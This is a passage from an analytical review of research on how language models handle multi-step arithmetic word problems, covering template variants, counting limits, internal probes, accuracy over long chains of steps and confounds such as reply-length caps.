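Their case is also stronger than the tests on total scores suggest. Because the originals and variants share templates, we can treat the originals as a fifty-first set and compare its score with those of the other fifty. For Phi-2, another small Microsoft model, the original score of 53% is more than three standard deviations above the average of 41.4%, which is very unlikely to be luck. GPT-4o's original score is almost exactly average. But the comparison is fair only if the original numbers are typical of those in the variants.

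### Larger numbers

At least one template cannot produce the original question it is based on. The original describes a child with 62 toys, of which 14 are bouncy balls, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200. The ICLR Blogposts re-analysis tested two models on plain additions and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three operations in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was less than one point.

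Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions were correct on GSM8K, and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. In a problem with four equations, the chance of getting all of them right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%. That accounts for about two of the 7.9 points the model lost in their study, although the 2026 re-run found a loss of only 3.4 points.

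Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and confirmed that those in the variants tend to be larger. They then re-ran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical method that lets each template have its own difficulty. Eight models did significantly worse on the variants. With 20 tests, luck should produce about one significant result, so some of these drops are almost certainly real. Four of the eight drops were still significant after the analysis accounted for number size.

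Phi-2 scored 60% on the original problems and 39.7% on the variants. When the eight solved examples were reformatted so that Phi-2 wrote short Python programs and a computer did the arithmetic, it scored 63% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. Phi-2 could evidently set up the new problems about as well as the old ones, and its earlier drop came mainly from calculation errors.

Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics, are the models most likely to have relied on memorised patterns. They lost 7.9 and 6.9 points, and the size of the numbers did not explain the drops. Rewording the solved examples in the prompt reduced the drops to 5.5 and 4.3 points. Examples that began by listing the known quantities and the goal reduced both to less than one point. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns, but they acknowledge that, in general, a drop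 that disappears with a new prompt could also reflect extreme sensitivity to format.

### Two tests from 2026

Hand-made templates are slow to write, and the choice of number ranges can undermine them. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) automates the process and avoids very large numbers. A language model reads a problem and its answer and writes a formula for the solution. A program checks that the formula gives the original answer. The model then proposes new values and lists the exact phrases to replace, and the program makes the replacements and calculates the new answer.

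In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 48 + 24 = 72. In the new version, she sells clips to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 30 + 6 = 36. Making a new version requires a list of the phrases to change, because a problem may mention the same quantity twice, and changing only one mention would make the problem contradict itself.

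OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS generated the variants, using only problems it had already solved. Of the 1,885 GSM8K problems it answered correctly, 732 led to variants that passed every check. GPT-OSS solved 87.8% of these variants, DeepSeek-R1 80.6% and Google's Gemma4 74.2%. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular problems, all three models scored above 96%.

Barker and colleagues report drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K, but they measure every drop from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved the originals of all 732 surviving problems, which the other two models had not. Gemma4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems, so it must have solved between 80% and 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS got right. If the surviving problems are typical of those 1,885, Gemma4 lost between 6 and 12 points instead of 26. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 gives a loss of 1 to 7 points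 instead of 19.

The drop for GPT-OSS needs a smaller correction. A model that makes occasional mistakes would fail a few of the problems it had solved if it tried them again. Since GPT-OSS scored 94.3% on the originals, this should account for no more than about 6 points of its 12-point drop, leaving at least 6 to explain. Some of the remainder may come from faulty variants, because automatic checks can miss subtle contradictions, or from long replies that broke off before the answer. Gemma4's score of 81.4% on the originals also looks low, given that the older and slightly smaller Gemma2-27b scored 89.7% on GSM8K's test questions in 2024.

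By contrast, *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) kept the numbers and the answer but changed the story, so that a problem about bacteria infecting people might become one about a rumour spreading. Because the numbers stayed the same, larger numbers cannot explain a drop in accuracy. Language models wrote the new versions, a program checked that the numbers matched, and two people reviewed each one. The team ran 12 recent models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, at least five times on each problem.

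All the models did significantly worse on the new stories, losing 4.0 points on average, compared with 1.2 points on simple paraphrases. They lost an average of 2.4 points on GSM-Symbolic and 8.3 points on GSM-Symbolic problems with new stories.

| Model | GSM8K with new stories | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Symbolic with new stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | −4.5 | −5.2 | −11.8 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | −2.6 | −1.3 | −7.6 |
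| o3 | −3.4 | −2.2 | −8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3.5 | −0.9 | −6.7 |
| Grok 3 | −3.7 | −0.8 | −7.1 |

(The figures are changes in percentage points from each model's score on GSM8K.)

These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary change of story, because the selection process favoured tricky variants. Singh and colleagues first tried the variants on three other models. They kept the ones on which the three models disagreed and discarded many that all three got right, since those might be too easy. With the strictest version of this filter, the combined changes lowered accuracy by about 28% on average.

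Some of the new stories also changed the chain. In one version of a shopping problem, Arjun has $1,100 and spends all but $11. In another, Priya has $1,100 and ends up with 1% of it. Both are left with $11, but Priya's version needs an extra step to calculate that amount, so a careful solver could reasonably find it harder.

Recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still lose some accuracy when the names, numbers or story change. On GSM-Symbolic, these models lose between 0.5 and 5.2 points, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

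### What a steady score rules out

If a model does as well with fresh names and numbers as with the originals, memorised answers cannot explain its success. But several shortcuts would pass the same test. In the stamp problem, a solver that ignores the names and uses every number in order gets 6 + 2 = 8, then 8 × 3 = 24, then 24 − 4 = 20, which is correct. Taking "more" as plus and "fewer" as minus also works, as does joining the numbers into one running expression. A memorised recipe with blanks for the names and numbers would pass too. Exposing these shortcuts takes a different kind of variant, such as one with a distractor, a reversed comparison or a new operation.

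A lower score is ambiguous too, unless the wrong answers are the ones memorisation predicts, such as 9 for the stamp problem. While checking their variants, Singh and colleagues found some in which the numbers had changed by mistake, yet models still gave the original answer. These individual cases do not show how common memorisation is, but they are more direct evidence of it than any of the drops in average accuracy.

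## How reliably models count in a single step

A model can fail a chained problem by getting a single hop wrong, which is easy to overlook when that hop is counting. If the marble problem listed Ann's marbles one by one ("red, blue, green" and so on) instead of giving their number, counting them would be a hop of its own. If the list has 11 marbles, then Ben has 14, Cal has 28 and Dee has 23. A model that miscounts the list as 12 but does everything else correctly will answer 25.

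That is a failed count. In a failed combination, the model counts 11 marbles but then links the quantities wrongly, perhaps by doubling Ann's marbles instead of Ben's, which gives 22 − 5 = 17. Marking answers only as right or wrong doesn't distinguish between these two errors. Anyone who assumes that a model can count to 11 will attribute the answer 25 to a failure to combine steps.

Counting is harder for language models than it looks because each running total depends on the one before it. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which process the items in a text in parallel and have to build up the total through a fixed number of layers. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2025) trained small transformers to count and then tested them on longer sequences. In one version, the models had seen all the number words they needed but no sequences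 of the new lengths. Only one of five ways to represent an item's position brought a four-layer model close to perfect, at 98.9%, while the others scored between 46% and 84%. Older recurrent networks, which read one item at a time, did not have this difficulty.

### How far models can count

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tests how many items large models can reliably count in a string such as "a, a, a, a". To find each model's limit, a program starts with 16 strings whose lengths are drawn at random from within 20% of 32 items. If the model's average error is under 5% of that central length, the program moves on to longer strings. After a failure, it narrows down the limit by testing between the longest length passed and the shortest one failed. All 126 model variants reached a limit, far below the amount of text they can take in.

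The 5% threshold is lenient, since a model could be off by four every time at around 100 items and still pass. Dai and Fan's *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026), a rewritten version of the study, drops the adaptive search and tests every length once, from 1 upwards. It defines counting capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact answer more often than not. Across 205 models, without tools, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Newer models do not always count further. With reasoning switched on, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 622 items and its successor, Claude Opus 5, reached 132.

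In the May version, Dai and Fan concluded that models count with a finite set of internal states, much as a person counts on fingers, and start guessing when the states run out. Past their limits, models often answered with round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose first error came at 27 items, an internal signal that had risen steadily with the count broke down at the same point. The limit also changed with the letter or the separator, which should not happen if the model has a single abstract counter.

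Accuracy collapses too suddenly to be explained by a model occasionally missing an item. If each item had the same small, independent risk of being missed, and accuracy fell to 50% at 100 items, it would fall from about 80% at 32 items to 20% at 232. When Dai and Fan retested ten models near their limits, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over a range one tenth of the model's capacity, or about 10 items for a capacity of 100.

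The finger analogy fits the later results less well. In five of six open models, a signal in the early layers kept rising with the true count beyond the limit, though more slowly, while the signal in the last layer fell. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past the limit, and its last digit was nearly always right. If the model had run out of states and was guessing, it would not keep getting the last digit right. But Gemini 3.7 Flash writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may have lost the hundred there.

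### Extra thinking time and the claim that models cannot count

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. The effect varied widely between models. Among the open models, reasoning raised capacity by 64% in one and 113% in another, but lowered it by 40% in a third, which recounted the items in groups until it ran out of tokens.

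Their explanation is that a written note helps only if the solver can tell which part of the text it refers to. After writing "37 so far", a model counting a row of identical a's has no way to find the 38th. Three models did much better on tasks where each intermediate value has a name, such as following a chain of pointers, and could handle loads up to several times their counting capacity. The marble problem also names its values, so "Cal has 14" refers to Cal wherever it appears. A low limit on counting identical letters is therefore poor evidence that a model will fail at a chain of named quantities.

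The May version's much stronger claim, that all language models are ["incapable of basic counting"], goes too far. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, gave the exact number at nearly every length up to 317. Guessing could not produce that result. Even a model that always narrowed the answer to four values, then guessed among them, would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right at more than half of 49 lengths.

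Exact counting stops at some length in every model that Dai and Fan could measure properly. It is harder to say whether this means that the models lack a general procedure. Most people would also lose their place among 300 identical letters if they could not mark them, and a model cannot mark its input. In the rewritten version, Dai and Fan describe the limit as stable for a given model and kind of sequence, and they do not claim that counting well is necessary or sufficient for longer tasks.

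### When the right count does not reach the answer

Some models miscount lists that are far too short to exceed any plausible limit on their capacity. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B was right on all 20 lists of ten common words but on only one of the 20 lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, it nearly always counted too few.

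The right count was usually present inside a model even when it kept answering 12 for 11, as if following a crude rule instead of counting. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, to recover the length of the list. Depending on the model, the probe was right in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model was wrong, compared with about 7% by chance. When three of the models had to enumerate the items before giving a total, their accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. The items were different words, so each item the model wrote down had a clear place in the list.

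In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) looked for the same gap in short passages about animals, with questions such as how many cats appear. The design combines six counts from 1 to 12, three levels of distractors such as dogs, four passage lengths and three spacings, giving 216 conditions with 20 passages each. Every count occurs at every length, so a probe cannot predict the number of cats from the length of the passage.

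In Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, a probe predicted the count almost perfectly (R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). Garcia tested the model's answers on passages with counts from 1 to 9. Even when limited to those nine digits, the model was right 13.7% of the time, little better than the 11.1% expected from random guessing. Rounding the probe's estimate to the nearest whole number gave the right answer 98.7% of the time.

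Garcia attributes the errors to the geometry of the model's output layer, which has a direction for each digit and gives the highest score to the digit whose direction best matches the internal state. The direction that carries the count is almost at right angles to all nine digit directions, so the count has little influence on the choice. Retraining only the output weights for the nine digits raised accuracy to 60.7% when the model had to pick a digit, but accuracy was 0% when it could write freely. Adjusting the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, raised accuracy to 83.1% when the model wrote freely, so the output layer is only part of the problem.

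The failure also depends heavily on how the question is asked. Without retraining, the same model chose the right digit for 88.7% of more natural passages, and 91% in a chat format that let it write several steps. On 252 GSM8K problems with single-digit answers, Garcia found that the probe recovered almost no information about the answer (R² of at most 0.016). The study is good evidence that a model can represent a count it fails to report, but not that it represents the answer to a chained problem in the same way.

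### Whether it matters what the model counts

An exact counting procedure would work equally well for cities and chemicals. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) tested whether language models count this consistently, using lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers and symbols. The lists ranged from 7 to 650 items and contained no duplicates or distractors. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst kinds of item was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2.

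The smaller gaps may be due to chance. Each model was tested on 80 lists of each kind. If a model's true accuracy were 50% on all six kinds, its best and worst scores would still differ by about 14 points on average. The gap for o3 is far too large to be due to chance.

Ríos-García and colleagues checked several other explanations. Naming the separator in the question or putting tags around each item made almost no difference to o3. Equalising the number of tokens left gaps of more than 25 points in every model. With more reasoning effort, o3's accuracy hardly changed and its gap tended to widen. The researchers conclude that language models only approximate algorithms, in a way that depends on what the input means.

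There is good evidence that o3's counting depends on the kind of item, but the items' meaning may not be the cause. When the team scrambled the tokens inside each item and named the separator, the results were much the same as for intact items, which suggests that token patterns are responsible. Some lists were also close to o3's limit. Dai and Fan measured its capacity at 103 repeated letters, and one group of lists had 85 to 115 items. If the limit were 85 for chemicals and 115 for cities, a modest difference in capacity would look like complete failure on chemicals and complete success on cities. Capacity can't explain all the errors, however, because the harder kinds of item already caused errors in lists of 7 to 17.

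### Splitting a long list

If a model counts short lists well, it can count a long one in pieces. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) divided lists of repeated words with vertical bars, as in "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple". They told the model to write down the count for each part and then add the counts. They also tested the bars and the written steps separately.

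| Model and list length | Plain list, answer only | Plain list, written steps | Divided list, answer only | Divided list, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 11–20 items | 38% | 45% | 20% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 items | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

Hasani and colleagues conclude that a model needs both the bars and the written steps. That holds for Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved greatly with either one alone.

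The strategy works because each count stays small. Inside Qwen2.5 7B, the count starts again at each bar, and the total for a part is stored mainly at its last item and the comma after it. The model copies these totals into its written steps, then adds them up. To confirm this, the team used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input. In one example, one response has the part counts 7, 4 and 8, and another has 5, 6 and 3. Swapping the internal states behind the 4 and the 6 changed the totals from 19 to 21 and from 14 to 12, as swapping the numbers would.

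The bars also provide landmarks, which a row of identical items lacks. But the researchers had to place them, which required knowing how many items the model could count reliably. Even with the bars, Qwen2.5 7B scored only 24% on lists of 41 to 50 items, partly because each extra part adds another chance for error. In effect, the strategy turns one long count into a small chained problem, which a model can fail by miscounting a part or by adding the parts incorrectly.

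### Measuring the single step first

Before testing a chain, researchers should therefore measure how accurately the model performs each hop alone. In the marble example, they would ask the model to count Ann's marbles in the list, then calculate the final answer from that count. Dee has 2 × (Ann's marbles + 3) − 5, which is twice Ann's number plus one. If the model counts 12 and answers 25, it miscounted but combined the steps correctly. If it counts 11 and answers 17, it more likely made the error when combining the steps.

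The single-step test should use the same items, list length and answer format as the chain, and allow the same written steps. List length matters, for example, because Qwen 2.5 32B scored perfectly on lists of ten words but did much worse on lists of eleven.

A model that counts correctly in isolation may still miscount in the middle of a larger task. In Dai and Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity fell to 67% of its usual level when it also had to follow a chain of pointers. A second variant of the problem removes the need to count by stating that Ann has 11 marbles. If the model now gives the correct answer, 23, its earlier mistake was in the counting; if it is still wrong, the mistake is in the later hops.

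## Lengthening the chain

With fifty people instead of four, the marble problem would be much longer, but no single step would be harder. If a solver gets each hop right with probability p, and mistakes on different hops are independent, it gets all k hops right with probability p^k. At p = 0.99, it answers 97% of three-hop problems correctly, but only 61% of fifty-hop problems. This solver uses no shortcut, so lower accuracy on longer chains is not by itself evidence of a shortcut.

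By the same formula, accuracy falls to a chosen level s after ln(s) ÷ ln(p) hops. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the horizon length. For s = 50%, it is 69 hops at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. On three-hop problems, solvers with these two values of p would score 97.0% and 99.7%, a difference that a test of 100 questions could easily miss.

Slips are much less likely to explain a sudden drop in accuracy just past the longest chain in training. At p = 0.99, going from 20 hops to 21 reduces the number of right answers by only 1%. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 20% at that point has probably learned something that works only up to 20 hops. The wrong answers can help confirm this. If a model trained on chains of up to three hops answers a five-hop marble problem with Dee's 9, it has probably stopped where its training problems stopped.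 This test suits small models that researchers train themselves, because they know how long the training chains were.

Joining problems together tests a model without requiring knowledge of its training data. If a model solves 90% of one set of problems and 80% of another, it should solve about 72% of random pairs in which the first answer feeds into the second. A score well below 72% means joining the problems causes errors.

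### Accuracy over a hundred operations

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 models on *GSM-∞* problems of increasing length, without the distractors that lower scores further. On the hard set, which includes unstated multiplication and division, DeepSeek-R1 scored above 50% until about 100 operations, compared with 18 for GPT-4o. R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 94.3% and 94.2% on problems of up to 30 operations, but o3-mini fell below 50% at 70. These scores date from early 2025, and newer models can complete much longer tasks of some kinds.

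Accuracy fell along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, rather than as p^k predicts. On forward problems in the medium set, Zhou and colleagues found that a sigmoid closely fitted the scores of each of three models of very different ability (R² above 0.98). The curve starts almost flat near 100%, drops steeply and levels off near zero. Its formula is 1 ÷ (1 + e^((k − m)/w)), where m is the length at which accuracy reaches 50% and w sets how gradual the drop is. Each extra operation removes a constant share of the remaining right answers under p^k, but under a sigmoid that share is roughly (1 − accuracy) ÷ w, which is close to zero on short problems and grows with length.

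The thresholds that Zhou and colleagues report for the hard set make it possible to check whether p is constant. If it is, accuracy falls to 10% at ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 3.3 times the length at which it falls to 50%, whatever the value of p.

| Model | First below 50% | First below 10% | 10% point predicted by p^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 operations | over 130 | 332 |
| o3-mini | 70 | 110 | 233 |
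| o1-mini | 50 | 90 | 166 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 40 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 30 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 17 | 20 |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | 6 | 26 | 20 |

Seventeen models fell below 10% accuracy within the range tested, and all but Jamba did so sooner than p^k predicts. A mixture of easy and hard problems would instead delay the drop, because the easy ones would keep accuracy up at long lengths. Individual operations must therefore be less reliable in long problems than in short ones.

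Worse performance on longer problems is still not a sign of a shortcut, because a longer problem has more quantities to search through at every step. A person working on paper would also find the eightieth line harder than the eighth. A problem with 100 operations may have a chain much shorter than 100 steps.

Zhou and colleagues let two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, try each problem many times and took the best result. The models' overall score, the area under the curve of accuracy against length, rose by about the same amount each time the number of attempts doubled. The team presents this as a sign of inefficiency, since the number of attempts grows exponentially while the score rises only linearly. But a solver that makes random slips would show the same pattern. If each attempt at a problem with k operations succeeds with probability p^k, then N attempts will probably include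 a success as long as p^k is not much smaller than 1/N, so each doubling of N extends the reachable length by the same number of operations. A solver with a fixed shortcut would gain little from more attempts, because it would keep giving the same wrong answer.

In the medium set, 17 of the 18 models did better on forward problems than on reverse problems, which hide the starting value. The average advantage was equivalent to about six more operations at perfect accuracy. In the hard set, it was only about one and a half operations, and five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better on reverse problems. The keyword rule fails on reverse problems, so it can explain little of the success of models that do equally well in both directions.

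### Why later steps go wrong more often

A model can fail a long problem because it does not know what to do next, or because it knows but does it wrong. Sinha and colleagues isolated the second kind by telling models exactly what to do. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a value from −99 to 99. Then they named one word per turn and asked for the running total.

All but the two smallest models in the main test were almost perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without written steps, even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

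Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Mistakes carried over from earlier turns therefore do not alone explain the decline.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. With no errors in the record, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the team inserted, the worse the models did, an effect they call self-conditioning. They propose that models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a text full of errors makes another error more likely. Smaller models lost accuracy even with no errors in the record, which suggests that length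 has a separate effect.

Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption behind p^k, but it is a poor explanation for the sigmoid. It makes mistakes more likely only after the first one, which usually ruins the answer anyway. It therefore matters mainly for models that might otherwise correct a mistake. The effect of length is a better candidate because it can make even the first mistake more likely.

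Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each reply showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Another test gave reasoning models all the words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy over k steps follows p^k, GPT-5 makes about one mistake in every 9,800 steps.

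Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a sum is easier than a chain in one respect. A model can look up the values in a sum in any order and add them in groups, but in a chain it has to work out Cal's marbles before Dee's. The result shows that GPT-5 can be extremely reliable over thousands of simple steps, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 could follow a marble chain that long.

### Joining two problems

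*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) joined pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first, X, became a number in the second. In one pair, the first problem has 27 unicorns. A third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female, so X is 6. In the second problem, Peter's locker measures X cubic inches. It is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's locker measures 48 cubic inches.

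The team made 1,200 such pairs, called Compositional GSM, and tested each model on the first problems alone, on the second problems with X already filled in, and on the pairs. If S₁ and S₂ are the scores on the first and second problems, the expected score on the pairs is S₁ × S₂. The reasoning gap is the actual score minus this product.

| Model family | Larger or more expensive model | Points below the product | Smaller or cheaper model | Points below the product |
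|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.8 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 4.9 | 8B | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 18.0 | 9B | 37.3 |

GPT-4o's gap is small enough to be due to chance, but most of the others are too large for that to be likely. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored above 90% on ordinary GSM8K problems, and those scores did not show the difference. Training in mathematics did not reliably close the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more than 80% of a set of high school competition problems but fewer than 60% of the pairs, 21.9 points below the product.

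Hosseini and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised GSM8K. The second problems have a changed number and a new answer, but most models did about as well on them as on the originals, so memorised answers cannot explain the gap.

They blame two other causes. Some models did worse on the first problem when a second one followed it, although the first did not depend on the second. These models overlooked details such as the word "each" or a rate "per month". Models also failed second problems that they could solve alone, even after getting the first one right.

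In four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, the team separated the difficulty of using an earlier result from the effect of extra text. Accuracy on a second problem hardly fell when an unrelated problem came before it, but fell much more when solving it required the first problem's answer. The amount of text was similar in both cases, so the difficulty must come largely from using the earlier result.

This is stronger evidence against reliable stepwise computation than a falling curve, because the product already accounts for mistakes on the separate problems. But it does not identify a particular shortcut. Replacing a locker's volume with a number of unicorns is odd, and a careless person might also lose track of X.

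When the models wrote a short program instead of an explanation, the number of pairs solved rose by 149% for Mistral 7B and 69% for Llama 3 8B, but by only 2% for Llama 3 70B. In the program, a single line passes the first answer to the second problem. Some of the smaller models' trouble may therefore have been in keeping track of the first answer and using it in the second problem, although the computer also did the arithmetic for them.

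A training experiment is more suggestive of shortcuts. Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B further on GSM8K problems. Over the first 100 steps, its scores on single problems and on pairs both improved. By 400 steps, its score on single problems had risen further, but its score on pairs had dropped. The later training must have taught the model something that helps with problems in the usual GSM8K format but hurts when that format changes.

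### Depth, width and sentence order

Two problems of the same length can have different structures. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2024) generates word problems from proof trees, diagrams that join the stated facts step by step to reach the answer. The depth of a tree is the number of steps on its longest path, and its width is the number of stated facts. The marble problem is linear, whereas in a nonlinear problem some steps combine two earlier results.

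Suppose Dee has as many marbles as Ben and Gus together, and Gus has 2 more than Flo. The solver has to work out Ben's count, retain it while working out Gus's, and then add the two.

Opedal and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the trees became deeper and wider, and that nonlinear problems were especially hard. Part of the difficulty comes from the extra steps. A linear problem of depth 5 has five steps, but a nonlinear one can have up to 31 if every step combines two earlier results until the stated facts are reached. A solver that gets 98% of steps right would solve 90% of the five-step problems and 53% of the 31-step ones. A fair comparison between linear and nonlinear problems therefore has to match the total number of steps as well as the depth.

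The models were also sensitive to the order of the sentences. This is more informative, because moving a sentence changes neither the steps nor the answer, so p^k predicts the same accuracy. A solver that uses every number in the order it appears would fail once that order no longer matched the chain. But a careful reader would also have to search harder for the next fact and may pick the wrong one, so telling the two apart requires examining the wrong answers.

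### Many hops on a grid

Arithmetic mistakes complicate all these results, but they play no part in *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), which tests spatial reasoning. A program generates a random walk across a grid, never visiting the same square twice, and places an object at each stop. One sentence describes each step, for example "XDT is over XGX". The program then shuffles the sentences, and the question is where the last object is in relation to the first, or the reverse. There are eight possible answers, from "above" to "lower-left", and the number of hops equals the number of sentences needed to find the answer.

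GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. They still scored well above guessing level at ten hops, but their scores dropped considerably by fifty and approached guessing level at a hundred. The scores of the strongest open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, fell after far fewer hops.

| Hops | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| 2 | 83% | 67% | 60% | 50% |
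| 5 | 65% | 62% | 29% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 34% | 21% | 17% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| 50 | 17% | 17% | 18% | 12% |

At ten hops, o4-mini scored 52%, while random guessing would score about 12.5%. McPheat and colleagues therefore understate its performance when they describe every reasoning model except GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as near guessing level.

The drop from one hop to two is far larger than p^k predicts. A model that reads single sentences correctly 99% of the time should solve 98% of two-hop problems, but GPT-4o solved 60%. McPheat and colleagues point out that reasoning starts at two hops, because a one-hop question only asks about a sentence the model has just read.

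Another possible explanation is that the standard prompt is ambiguous. It lists the eight directions but does not specify that every step has the same length. If B is to the left of A, and C is to the upper right of B, then C is directly above A only if the two steps are equally long. Of the 56 possible pairs of directions that do not double back, 24 have answers that depend on the step lengths. A careful reader who could answer only the other 32 would score 57% if all the pairs were equally common, not far from GPT-4o's 60% or the 65% scored by OpenAI's o1. The prompt's solved examples are consistent with equal steps, so a model could infer the convention, and o4-mini apparently often did.

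On longer walks, the missing information matters nearly every time. McPheat and colleagues noticed that reasoning models declined to answer more often as the number of hops grew. At fifty hops, o1 scored 1%, far below chance. The team counted declining to answer as wrong because a logic program could solve every problem. But the program's rules assume equal steps, so its success does not show that the text alone contains enough information.

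The team also had models translate each story into formal statements and let the logic program work out the answer. With this help, GPT-4o solved about 90% of ten-hop problems, compared with 21% on its own, and about 60% of fifty-hop problems. GPT-4o could therefore read the sentences well enough at ten hops, but had trouble combining them, didn't know the convention about steps, or both. Stating the convention in the prompt would help to distinguish these causes.

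### When the reply runs out of room

Models have a maximum reply length, and researchers often set a lower limit to save money. If a model writes 40 tokens per step, a limit of 4,000 tokens cuts it off after 100 steps, however well it reasons. The resulting sudden drop in accuracy looks just like the one a shortcut would cause on chains longer than those in training.

On Zhou and colleagues' easiest problems, strong models could solve so many steps that their replies reached the output limit, about 4,000 tokens for many models, and accuracy collapsed. The team replaced these problems with bare assignments such as "v1235 equals v1468 plus 1" and asked for every variable with a given value. These questions were harder, so models began to fail before they reached the limit.

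Token limits may have affected other results too. Opedal and colleagues tested o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 with a cap of 4,096 tokens, which reasoning models can use up on a single hard question. McPheat and colleagues limited Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 512 tokens. Its score fell from 53% at three hops to 20% at ten, and some of its longer solutions may not have fit within the limit.

Output limits were also part of the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models collapsed on puzzles above a certain size. One puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, takes at least 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, or 1,023 for ten. Critics objected that a full list of moves could exceed the permitted length of a reply. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models found the correct plan but failed to carry it out, since they followed it for many moves before going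 wrong. Even a solver that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete the ten-disk puzzle without a mistake only 36% of the time.

Text length can also make a task look harder than it is. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) removes lines from logic proofs and asks models to fill the gaps. Some models stopped getting worse on the longest proofs, or even improved slightly, probably because a smaller share of the lines was missing. A separate set of 50 proofs has a median of 399 steps and 45 gaps, but the gaps are easier to fill because a simple program wrote the proofs and they repeat the same patterns.

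On that set, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 132 lines per problem and Claude Opus wrote 46, because Claude Opus returned nothing meaningful for about half of the problems. An empty reply is a failure, but it gives little evidence of which procedure the model was using. Researchers who compare a length curve with p^k, or look for a sudden drop, should therefore count empty, unfinished and wrong replies separately.

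## Adding quantities the answer does not need

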